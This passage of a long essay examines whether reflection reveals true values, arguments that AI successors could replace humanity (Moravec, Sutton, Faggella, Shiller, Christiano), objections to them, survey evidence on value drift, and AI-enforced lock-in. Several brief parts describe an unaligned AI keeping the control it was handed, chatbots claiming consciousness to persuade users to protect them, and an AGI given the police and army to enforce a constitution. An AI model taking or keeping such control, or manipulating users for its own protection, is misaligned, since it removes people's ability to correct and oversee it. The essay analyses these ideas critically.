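One of Hanson's readers raises a deeper objection to the idea that enough information and thought would reveal people's true values. Values depend on many things besides information, such as wealth, mood, status, and whether someone is at work or at rest, and the reader asks which of these conditions shows us true human values. A woman who is poor and angry about it might want to share everything she owns. Once she is rich and calm, she might want to fund an opera house. She could want either without being wrong about any fact.

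Angry people often make mistakes, which is a reason to prefer calm judgment. But a revolutionary could reply that comfortable people fail to notice injustice and that anger helps them see it. We could ask the woman which state she would rather judge from, but her answer might also depend on the state she was in when we asked.

A cautious response is to trust only the values that survive in every reasonable condition. If the woman condemns torture whether she is rich, poor, angry or calm, nobody has to decide which of these conditions is best. But this would leave many important questions open, such as how to weigh beauty against the relief of suffering.

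Readers have also disagreed about what an idealised self can tell us. In a discussion of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one participant objects that small disturbances can greatly alter people's values, and that even knowing about the extrapolation procedure would affect their curiosity and pursuit of status. Another points out that the procedure would ask a wiser version of you what you should want now, not what it wants for itself. You can recommend a film without wishing to see it again. This answers the worry that your wiser self would be bored by everything you now enjoy, but it leaves open which of many possible wiser selves to ask.

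Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a similar puzzle within a single life. Whether to take an umbrella depends partly on how much you value staying dry. Whether to have a child also depends on your values, but having the child may change them. If you would choose to stay childless based on your present values but to be a parent based on your later ones, it is unclear which values you should use to decide.

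For a population, the puzzle leads to a regress. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* considers a procedure that models human values and develops them further. It asks where the procedure should start, what rules it should follow, and on what basis we should decide both. Any answer relies on values, and someone can ask in turn whether those values came from a good process.

People who believe in moral facts can say the regress ends with those facts, though they still have to use their existing values to look for them. Others can stop at their present preferences about how to reflect, but this gives great authority to preferences they may have picked up by accident. A participant in the 2018 debate suggested that people in general could let their values change as long as those who controlled the AI kept theirs, so that the original values remained as a fixed reference. But this would prevent the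 most powerful people from learning anything new about what matters.

The regress is less of a problem in clear cases. The way the cult changed Elsa's values fails by her earlier values, by Ammann's tests, and by almost any other standard except the one the cult taught her. People can agree to forbid drugging and deception even if they cannot agree on an ideal process.

### Whether reflective people would agree

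If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, it would matter less who did the reflecting. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is unlikely that most people with power would both come to an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

They think today's moral agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, because views that match now may still diverge, like the train lines in Scott Alexander's analogy that share a route before splitting. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge.

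Past moral progress is also weak evidence, partly because almost anyone prefers the values they ended up with, as Carlsmith noted about the Greeks. Some past improvements happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens cannot protest, and digital minds might not if their makers designed them never to complain.

How likely people are to agree depends partly on metaethics. If there are moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth might be so strange that they would not want to act on it. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some might avoid learning the truth. If there are no moral facts, people may be more willing to follow their own conclusions but have less reason to reach the same ones. Carlsmith suggested that even utilitarians might disagree about the best kind of pleasure. They might also disagree about which kinds of mind could produce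 it most efficiently.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the common idea that reflective humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to settle detailed questions about values. If something else settles them, such as one view having much stronger arguments, it might persuade aliens and AIs as well. This makes it less important that our successors be human, and it gives us less reason to assume that even our own descendants would reach values we would endorse through reflection.

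They are more hopeful about trade among people who never agree. If most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Such arguments helped persuade MacAskill that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of under 1 per cent. But trade works badly if a few people hold all the power, and threats could ruin it. For instance, a group that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a group that did care handed over resources.

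Having similar values does not guarantee that people can trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie's values seem much closer to Bob's than to Claudia's, but she may gain more from a bargain with Claudia, because no single act of worship can serve both gods, whereas a temple and a forest may be able to share land.

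## The view that very different successors could still be good

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that whatever leads reflective humans to agree would also persuade aliens and machines. If they are right, it matters less whether our successors are human. Some writers go further and would welcome machines replacing us. They may regard the machines as our children, admire their intelligence, or expect them to have better lives than ours. A future could satisfy one of these hopes without the others. For example, a machine that learned everything it knows from human culture could still be miserable, and a highly intelligent machine might feel nothing.

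### Children of our minds

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had displaced it, and he denied that this would be oblivion. In *The Universal Robot*, he explains that humans have one heredity carried by DNA and another passed from mind to mind through example, language and books. He thinks the second already contains far more information, and a fully intelligent robot would let it continue without human bodies. Moravec expects such robots to learn our skills, share our goals and take over all essential work. They would then expand into space and leave the Earth to humans as a nature preserve.

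In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book, Brad Leithauser took Moravec to be predicting a division in the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals. A new branch does not have to destroy the old one, so humans could survive this version of succession.

The comparison with children depends on the machines sharing our goals, which their origins do not guarantee. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher from a major AI company who said over drinks that he could accept human extinction, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But training might teach a machine what we love without making it love the same things. It could, for example, learn about love from people's letters and use that knowledge to sell products.

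### More intelligent successors

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, an AI researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. His argument has four premises: humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should be run, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

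These claims describe the world and predict what will happen, so they cannot show that succession would be good. Patel accepted them and was still worried, and Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be bad. Sutton is optimistic for other reasons. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building a mind would show they had succeeded. He also sees a great transition from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to minds that can design other minds. In *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting this change with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. However, a successor is not good just because it was designed, since a paperclip-maximising machine would be designed too.

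Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change. Patel thinks a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

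Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because a change that people cannot refuse is not voluntary. Perhaps he means that individuals could decide how far to take part. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and hopes they would cooperate peacefully with humans who had different goals. This coexistence would last only if the machines continued to cooperate.

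Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, thinks a good successor needs more than intelligence. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In Vox's account, he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. A worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious. It would also have to spread consciousness much further than we could, and create forms of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* and other episodes of his podcast, Faggella asks his guests how they would define such a successor.

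A conscious mind that spread quickly might still be cruel to everyone it met. Whether Faggella's standard excludes such a mind depends on what he counts as moral value, and people who disagree about what has moral value will disagree about which successors are worthy.

### Shiller's argument from better lives

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a more careful argument, which has five main premises:

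1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness and love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice.
3. We should make future generations much better off when this would cost us comparatively little, even if different individuals would exist as a result.
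4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support better lives if we devoted them to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort, for instance if each generation were much smaller than the one before.

Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction. He does not want anyone to force this on people or to commit suicide. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

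Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a principle that most people accept. Suppose we get rich by burning cheap fuel, and our descendants inherit a much hotter planet. Our choices affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so most of those descendants would not have existed if we had acted differently. This means we have not made them worse off. Most people still think we would have acted wrongly, apparently because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller thinks it is then hard to explain why we would have no reason to choose a much better future when we could do so with little sacrifice.

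The argument depends heavily on the first premise, and Shiller admits that he cannot properly defend its claim about consciousness. If the artificial minds feel nothing, replacing humanity with them would be no different from extinction.

The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks. If the machines moved into space, as Moravec expects, they would hardly have to compete with humans for resources. Even on a crowded Earth, ten million people would use only about 0.1 per cent of what ten billion use, so removing them would free up almost no resources. Shiller accepts that we could keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity. His argument supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction.

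People are also unlikely to end humanity by free choice. Suppose 99 per cent of eight billion people had no children and the other 1 per cent had just enough to replace themselves. The population would level off at about 80 million, nearly all with parents who had refused to take part in ending humanity. Their values might well spread in the same way as the Hutterites'. Shiller does not think anyone should stop people from having natural children, so the replacement he defends might never be complete.

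Some people object that our imperfections give life depth, because achievements matter more when we might have failed. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections made their lives better, even insecurities that usually ruined their search for love. It would be surprising if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Others would prefer to improve humans rather than replace them. Shiller expects creating new beings to be easier than repairing human bodies and minds, which weren't designed for repair, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

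### Which successors we could trust

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which AIs it would be reasonable to hand the universe to even if they were not aligned, meaning that they were not trying to do what we wanted. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. A successor that achieved half of what we could have would fail this test, although it would be far better than extinction.

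Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI deserves our moral concern, for instance because it can suffer, and whether we should be happy for it to get what it wants. For example, we shouldn't torture a tyrant, because he can feel pain, but that doesn't mean we should give him an army. Christiano thinks the second question usually matters more for the long-term future.

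Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the galaxies with its own equivalent of profit as to imagine AIs as children who fill them with strange new art. Companies will also be able to design AIs that arouse our sympathy, and such an AI might be much better than a human at seeming human. Our sympathy would then be evidence of the designers' skill, but little evidence of what the AI would do with a galaxy. Christiano also worries that we might show AIs too little sympathy, because humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve their compassion.

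Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose researchers simulated evolution until it produced an intelligent civilisation. They could then test whether its members, in our position, would hand their own world to a decent alien civilisation instead of risking extinction. If researchers released only civilisations that would, decent civilisations everywhere could in effect swap places, each doing for others what it hoped others would do for it. Christiano admits the plan is wildly impractical, but he uses it to argue that if any unaligned successors would be good, there are probably many of them.

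A reader objected that we would trust such a civilisation only because we expected it to have roughly human values, in which case it would be aligned. The objection is partly right, but we can be glad that someone gets what they want without wanting it ourselves. For example, you might be delighted that your neighbour has filled her garden with dahlias, even if you would have planted beans.

Christiano guessed that these good outcomes might recover about 25 per cent of the value we would expect to lose by building unaligned AI. He was very unsure, and thought further reflection could reduce the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. He would still much prefer to build an aligned AI, because people could hand over control later if they decided that was best, but could not take it back from an unaligned successor that wanted to keep it.

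### Reasons to favour humans

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with biases in favour of our own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already rejected this kind of comparison in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures. Our values begin with human concerns and loyalties, and we can't judge from any other standpoint. He also distinguishes this attachment from racism, because "she is a human being" can by itself be a reason for helping someone, whereas racists usually invent some further fault in their victims.

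Williams imagines benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thinks a human who sided with them would have to answer the question "Which side are you on?" A defender of Shiller could reply that loyalty cannot justify every harm to outsiders. This seems right, but Williams needs only the weaker claim that we may resist our removal even if impartial judges would approve of it.

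For Williams, the speed of replacement matters mainly because it affects who counts as one of us. A sudden takeover by machines would immediately create two sides. If people and machines had lived together for five hundred years, married each other and mourned each other's dead, human loyalty might extend to both. But Williams would find a slow replacement no more acceptable than a fast one if people still saw it as a defeat.

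G. A. Cohen defends a different kind of partiality in "Rescuing Conservatism". He thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. If you love a painting, you value that painting and not just the amount of beauty it contains. Cohen accepts that other considerations can outweigh this reason, so a large enough improvement might still justify the loss. Shiller's successors might offer such an improvement, but their lives would have to be better than human lives by enough to make up for the loss of humanity.

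Sudden replacement would destroy existing people, friendships and cities. Gradual replacement could spare every living person and still destroy things Cohen might want to conserve, such as languages, traditions and perhaps the human species. Humanity might survive if humans slowly modified themselves, but not if they dwindled and Shiller's separate population of machines replaced them. Similarly, most people would say that a cathedral survives if masons replace its stones one by one over eight centuries, but not if they build a finer one next door and let the first fall down.

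In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you expected to live a normal life but knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing her work. Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more people are born. He thinks many people would lose confidence in the value of what they were doing. Our projects seem to depend on what Scheffler calls the collective afterlife, the survival of people we will never meet.

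This threatens Shiller's premise that humanity could end in comfort. He replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could themselves provide the collective afterlife, because human-like lives would continue after we died. They could finish the researcher's work, but machines that never fell ill would have little use for a cure for cancer. A composer might be content if the successors played her music and argued about it, but less so if they only kept the recordings. Gradual replacement fits Scheffler's view better than sudden replacement because each generation has time to pass on its projects, but only if the successors want to continue them.

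### When succession would be a catastrophe

Even writers who welcome succession would call some forms of it catastrophic. Successors that were not conscious, like Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, would fail both Shiller's standard and Faggella's. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious.

A utilitarian might still take the risk. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the machines would be conscious, and that conscious machines would have lives twice as good as ours. If the populations were equal, the machines' expected well-being would be 1.4 times ours. But if Christiano is right that delay in settling space would lose very little value, a century of research first would be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the 30 per cent chance of replacing everyone with machines that feel nothing.

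Replacement by unconscious machines could also be worse than ordinary extinction. If humans destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, other intelligent life might later flourish elsewhere. Unconscious machines that spread through the universe might take the planets where that life would have lived.

Widespread suffering would be even worse, and indifferent successors might cause it if pain were an efficient way to direct their workers. Shiller's argument would then count against the successors, however intelligent they were.

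Shiller and Sutton oppose imposing replacement on people, and Moravec expects humans to keep the Earth. Others are less protective of humans. Vox describes a biologist who attended the symposium, wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive the transformation. It also describes Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the effective accelerationism movement, who wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

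Dispossession can be harder to recognise than killing. Machines might buy so much land and energy that few people could afford to raise children. Humanity would then shrink gradually and without violence, much as it does in Shiller's proposal, but people would not have chosen this at any stage.

### Why the idea appeals to people

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit asks why people come to believe that AI should replace humanity, whether or not they are right. Many people who build AI have heard that it might kill everyone, but also want to see themselves as good. Kulveit argues that they can relieve this tension by believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir, which makes them heroes for building it. The same belief comforts people who fear extinction, dread becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or assume that new technology always makes life better.

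People accept this view more easily because they already condemn human cruelty and prejudice, love their children, and tell stories about the direction of history. AI systems may add to this effect. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may persuade its users to protect it, though developers often train their systems to deny it.

Kulveit considers succession views false and dangerous. One argument is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery. Another is that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, before making such a decision. Kulveit also argues that an AI's skill at persuading people is not evidence of moral insight. Some of these arguments allow that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over control.

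One reader, Richard Ngo, objected that someone could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they have a very important secret insight. A third doubted that most enthusiasts had ever felt the fear their belief is supposed to relieve. Kulveit replied that succession views need a special explanation because they do not help people predict events or cooperate, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms the essay describes.

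Kulveit's explanation seems to fit engineers better than it fits Shiller, who states his premises and invites sceptics to reject one. If AI developers have a strong motive to believe in succession, their agreement is weaker evidence that it would be good, but this does not show which premise is false. It also does not answer one reader's claim that humans will probably destroy themselves with or without AI, in which case a powerful AI might at least preserve intelligence. To assess that claim, we would need to know how likely humans are to survive without AI, and whether the intelligence that outlived them would be conscious.

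## How far values have moved and whether the movement can stop

The more fragile you think value is, the more it matters how far values will move if nobody intervenes, and whether they will ever stop. We can learn only a limited amount from history, because researchers have surveyed values in many countries for only about four decades.

### What surveys have found

Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and started its eighth round in January 2024. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to test whether national values were becoming more alike. They put the answers to 40 questions that had appeared in every round on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of the national averages. The spread grew for 27 questions, and it grew most for those about individual freedom. For the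 question of whether homosexuality can be justified, it grew by 141 per cent.

Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the survey's first and most recent results for each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Other countries moved in the same direction but still grew further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong. Average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half.

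Shifts as large as Canada's are unusual. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, examined 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that answers to most of them barely moved. Homosexuality was the only subject on which opinion changed a great deal in country after country. To measure how much new generations contributed to each change, they compared two statistical models. The first used only year of birth, and the second also allowed each generation's views to change over time. For American views on homosexuality, the first model explained about two-thirds as much of the variation as the second. Much of the change therefore came from younger people replacing older ones, but many adults must have changed their minds too.

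Differences in birth rates can push the world's values the other way. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, in *Cultural Evolution*, points out that nearly all the most secular countries have too few births to replace their populations, while many religious societies have fertility rates two or three times the replacement level. As a result, more people hold traditional religious views than ever before, even though many countries have become less religious. The Hutterites are a small-scale example of this kind of aggregate drift.

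### Changes in values, beliefs and circumstances

Some of these changes are in beliefs or in what people value as a means, rather than in ultimate values. Argentines' confidence in their courts shifted around the time of the trials of the former military dictatorship, which is best understood as a change in belief about the courts. Obedience in children is often valued as a means. Parents who live beside a busy road or under a violent regime may want it mainly to keep their children alive.

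Views on homosexuality are harder to classify. A man might come to accept it because he no longer believes that God forbids it or that it harms anyone, in which case his ultimate values may not have changed. Or he might come to care more about letting people live as they choose. He would give the survey the same answer in both cases.

Changing circumstances may explain much of the rest. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart links the growing emphasis on freedom to rising "existential security", as more people could take survival for granted. A hungry person and a well-fed one might want the same things but prioritize them differently. If that were the whole explanation, everyone's priorities should have changed as they grew richer. Inglehart found that the change came largely between generations, which suggests that a secure childhood has a lasting effect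 on what people care about.

Values may also change circumstances. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that growing wealth and a growing emphasis on freedom predicted each other across 49 nations.

The abolition of slavery was a larger change than any of these, but nobody surveyed opinion while it was happening. In 1800 slavery was legal in most of the Americas. Brazil was the last country there to abolish it, in 1888, and hardly anyone defends slavery today. Some slaveholders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and could have come to oppose slavery without changing their values. Others understood the suffering but cared more about profit, and would have needed different values. After abolition, later generations grew up without income that depended on slavery, so they had less reason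 to make excuses for it. The change in ultimate values may therefore have been smaller than the change in law and opinion, though it was probably still large.

### Technology or drift

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that value drift has been a major cause of long-run social change. Farming brought more disease, inequality and slavery, but not because foragers had come to want them. Values did change, but Garfinkel thinks they largely followed changes in technology and the economy. The available technology makes some kinds of society more likely to arise and survive than others, and over thousands of years this bias can outweigh chance differences in what people want. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did.

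In an online discussion of this argument, another participant offered vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. The contrast holds even for southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's, so technology and geography do not obviously explain it. The difference matters a great deal today if factory farming is one of the largest sources of human-caused suffering.

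Garfinkel agreed that partly random cultural differences can be important and lasting. Europe, for example, has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years. But he thought technology mattered more over long enough periods. Both claims can be true, because a difference that is small compared with everything else that distinguishes two societies can still matter enormously to the animals they raise.

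A third participant agreed with Garfinkel about the past but expected drift to matter more in the future, because people will have more freedom to shape their surroundings. Garfinkel said that random drift could become relatively more important if selection weakened.

### Whether drift has a limit

Hanson thinks the history of values looks like a random walk, so he sees no obvious limit to how far they can drift. Suppose we could measure values on a single scale, such as how much people prefer freedom to obedience, and each generation moved one unit in a random direction. Many steps would cancel out, so the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of generations. It would be 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000. The distance would grow more and more slowly, but it would never stop growing.

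This leaves out human nature. Each child is born with a brain built from much the same genes as every earlier generation's, so children do not begin exactly where their parents ended up. Suppose each generation keeps only 90 per cent of its parents' deviation from a fixed human nature and then takes its own random step of typical size s. The typical distance from that nature eventually stops growing at a value D, where D² = 0.81D² + s², so D is about 2.3s. The table compares this with a weaker pull towards human nature, in which each generation keeps 99 per cent of the deviation, and with no pull.

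| Generations | Typical distance with no pull | If each generation keeps 99% | If each generation keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2s | 3.0s | 2.2s |
| 100 | 10s | 6.6s | 2.3s |
| 1,000 | 32s | 7.1s | 2.3s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 7.1s | 2.3s |

We can't tell from modern surveys which column is right, because they span only four decades, which is less than two generations. Even after two generations, the typical distance is 1.41s with no pull and 1.35s with the strongest pull in the table. A much longer comparison might help. One participant in the discussion with Garfinkel thought that human values 150,000 years ago were not very different from ours on an absolute scale. That is about 5,000 generations, over which values with no pull would typically move 71s. If people then loved their children and resented cheats much as we do, something has probably been holding values in place. But the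 similarity is a guess, because those people left no record of what they cared about.

The changes recorded in surveys do not look like independent random steps either. The seven questions on which countries diverged most all concern individual freedom or obedience. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike even as countries worldwide diverged. These patterns suggest that countries were responding to shared influences, or to one another.

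A steady influence moves values further than chance does. If technology pushed every generation the same distance m in the same direction, an unrestricted population would move 100m in 100 generations. A population following the 90 per cent rule would settle about 10m from where it started. So human nature could limit the effect of a constant push, but might not help much if the push kept getting stronger.

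Values also vary along many dimensions. A random walker on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about 34 per cent, and it falls further as dimensions are added. One of Hanson's readers puts this more strongly, remarking that drift to the left or right eventually reverses but a walker in a high-dimensional space never returns. Attitudes to sex may swing between strict and relaxed for centuries, but we should not expect a whole culture to return to its earlier values in every respect at once. A pull towards human nature would still limit how far values move. With 100 independent dimensions and the 90 per cent rule, they would typically settle about 23s from the centre, which might be too far for someone who thinks that every dimension matters.

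### Successors without the same pull

Uploads and AIs might not share this pull. A copy of an upload starts with the original's current values, so it keeps any deviation in full. Garfinkel thinks human biology creates at least a very strong bias towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, adds that people could edit a computer's goals and design much faster than evolution can alter a brain. He would expect advanced AI to speed up drift unless someone worked hard to prevent it.

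The steps could therefore become larger and more frequent just as the pull disappeared. At one generation a day, uploads would go through 10,000 generations in about 27 years. If each generation made a random change of size s, their values would typically move about 100 times s. But software can also be copied exactly, so s could be zero. Digital minds could drift much further than humans or not at all, depending on how carefully someone maintained them. AIs might also have a pull of their own, for example if developers trained every new model from scratch on the same record of human culture.

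In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) studied value change in simulated societies of AI characters. They created 1,238 personas from people's answers to the World Values Survey and ran the simulation separately with three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B. Pairs of personas discussed subjects such as retirement ages and limits on farmers' water use. Each persona had about six conversations on average and received a summary of its earlier ones. Another AI model then judged which values each persona had expressed.

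Few individual personas drifted. By the stricter of two measures, between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent of them expressed different values over their whole history than in their first two conversations, depending on the model. The population nevertheless ended up looking quite unlike the one the researchers had specified:

| Share of personas | As assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
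| Traditional and focused on survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Moderate on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values clearly in their first two conversations, so most of the distortion was there from the beginning. In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country and occupation. With GPT-4o, 71 per cent then expressed their assigned values clearly, compared with 44 per cent in the main experiment. The models' assumptions about an elderly farmer, for example, may have overridden the values assigned to that persona.

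This is weak evidence about real successors. A model played the personas from written instructions, and nothing they experienced altered the model. They did not reproduce, compete for resources or live with the results of their choices. Six conversations is also a very short history, and Atif and colleagues do not claim that their simulation resembles the way human values change. The simulation still illustrates how the first attempt to copy a population can lose its mix of values, before any drift begins.

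### How values could stop changing

Values have always changed, but this does not prove that they always will. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He thinks several causes of past change could soon disappear. Rulers might stop dying, and they might design their successors, and even their citizens, to agree with them, so that a dictatorship would not need to watch anyone. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. If Garfinkel is right about the past, this would remove the main cause of long-run change.

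MacAskill also summarises a proposal from *AGI and Lock-in* for how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then give the AGI control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. The AGI's goals might shift as it learned, so the government would regularly reload the original version and use it to check the current one, much as a supreme court might if it could question the people who wrote the constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

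A government would not need all this technology at the start. If it could hold power securely for 10 years, it might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the government would have ruled for more than 10,000 years after ten of them.

This works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If the risk were 5 per cent in every period, the government would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and would certainly lose power eventually. If the risk began at 5 per cent and halved each period, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power.

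*Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long lock-in might last, points out that even a tiny yearly chance of ending, if constant, adds up over cosmic time and makes any lock-in temporary. If that chance is one in a million, a lock-in will last about a million years on average, which is far longer than recorded history but very short compared with the trillions of years for which the smallest stars will shine. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

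MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He does not claim that lock-in is certain.

### Why values might keep changing

Tomasik accepts that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals. He quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a book-loving agent would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from altering it to enjoy burning books, because its future self would destroy what it now loves. Tomasik also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around for long enough may fall in, and it will then stay there until something knocks it out. But the ball may never fall in, and he leans towards thinking that preserving goals will be quite hard.

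One difficulty in stopping value change is that a society may not have a single set of goals to protect. Its direction depends on many agents who bargain, quarrel and influence one another, and even a single human brain contains competing impulses. A government could try to give everyone identical values. Totalitarian states have tried something like this with moderate and short-lived success, though it would be easier if citizens were software that the government could edit.

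Repeated self-improvement could also corrupt a mind's goals. If each redesign has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million redesigns and practically no chance of surviving a billion. Yudkowsky argues that an AI should prove each change safe before making it. Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for systems that learn in complicated ways their designers barely understand. A mind may also be unable to judge a successor much more intelligent than itself.

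The same problem affects the plan to reload an original AGI. The original could easily notice that its successor was burning libraries, but might not understand a subtle reinterpretation of the constitution by a mind a thousand times more capable. The government could avoid this by never improving the guardian. That would be safest for a power with no rivals, since any other power might fall behind competitors who kept improving theirs.

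Even if every agent's goals were fixed, power could move between agents. Christiano once suggested that machines might share their owners' values more reliably than children or employees do, so a group with 1 per cent of the world's wealth could keep about 1 per cent of the influence. Tomasik replied that this would hold only on average. If a hundred such groups invested in different companies, a few might end up owning most of the world while others lost everything. Wars and revolutions would also redistribute wealth, and not at random, because people with similar values tend to live near one another and weaker groups often unite against the strongest. Christiano agreed that shares could vary considerably.

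The outcome also depends on when values are preserved. Tomasik expects so much drift before anyone manages to preserve their goals that the preserved values may be almost completely alien to us. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that noticed its ancestors' tails growing longer and predicted that the trend would continue for ever. Our trend towards wider compassion may be just as temporary. MacAskill thinks the decisive events could come within our lifetimes, which would leave much less time for drift. The values that lasted would then probably be recognisable to us, but they might be those of whoever happened to hold power at the time.

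## Criteria for calling a change in values catastrophic

Even if we knew how far values would move, people could still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe. Many writers start from Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord adds that the destruction must be irrevocable. *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that "humanity" here includes our descendants and is not limited to our own species. Replacement by uploads or machines is therefore not automatically a catastrophe.

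Ord leaves open how to measure potential. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses two possible measures. One is the value of the best future still open to us. The other is the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

### The best future and the expected future

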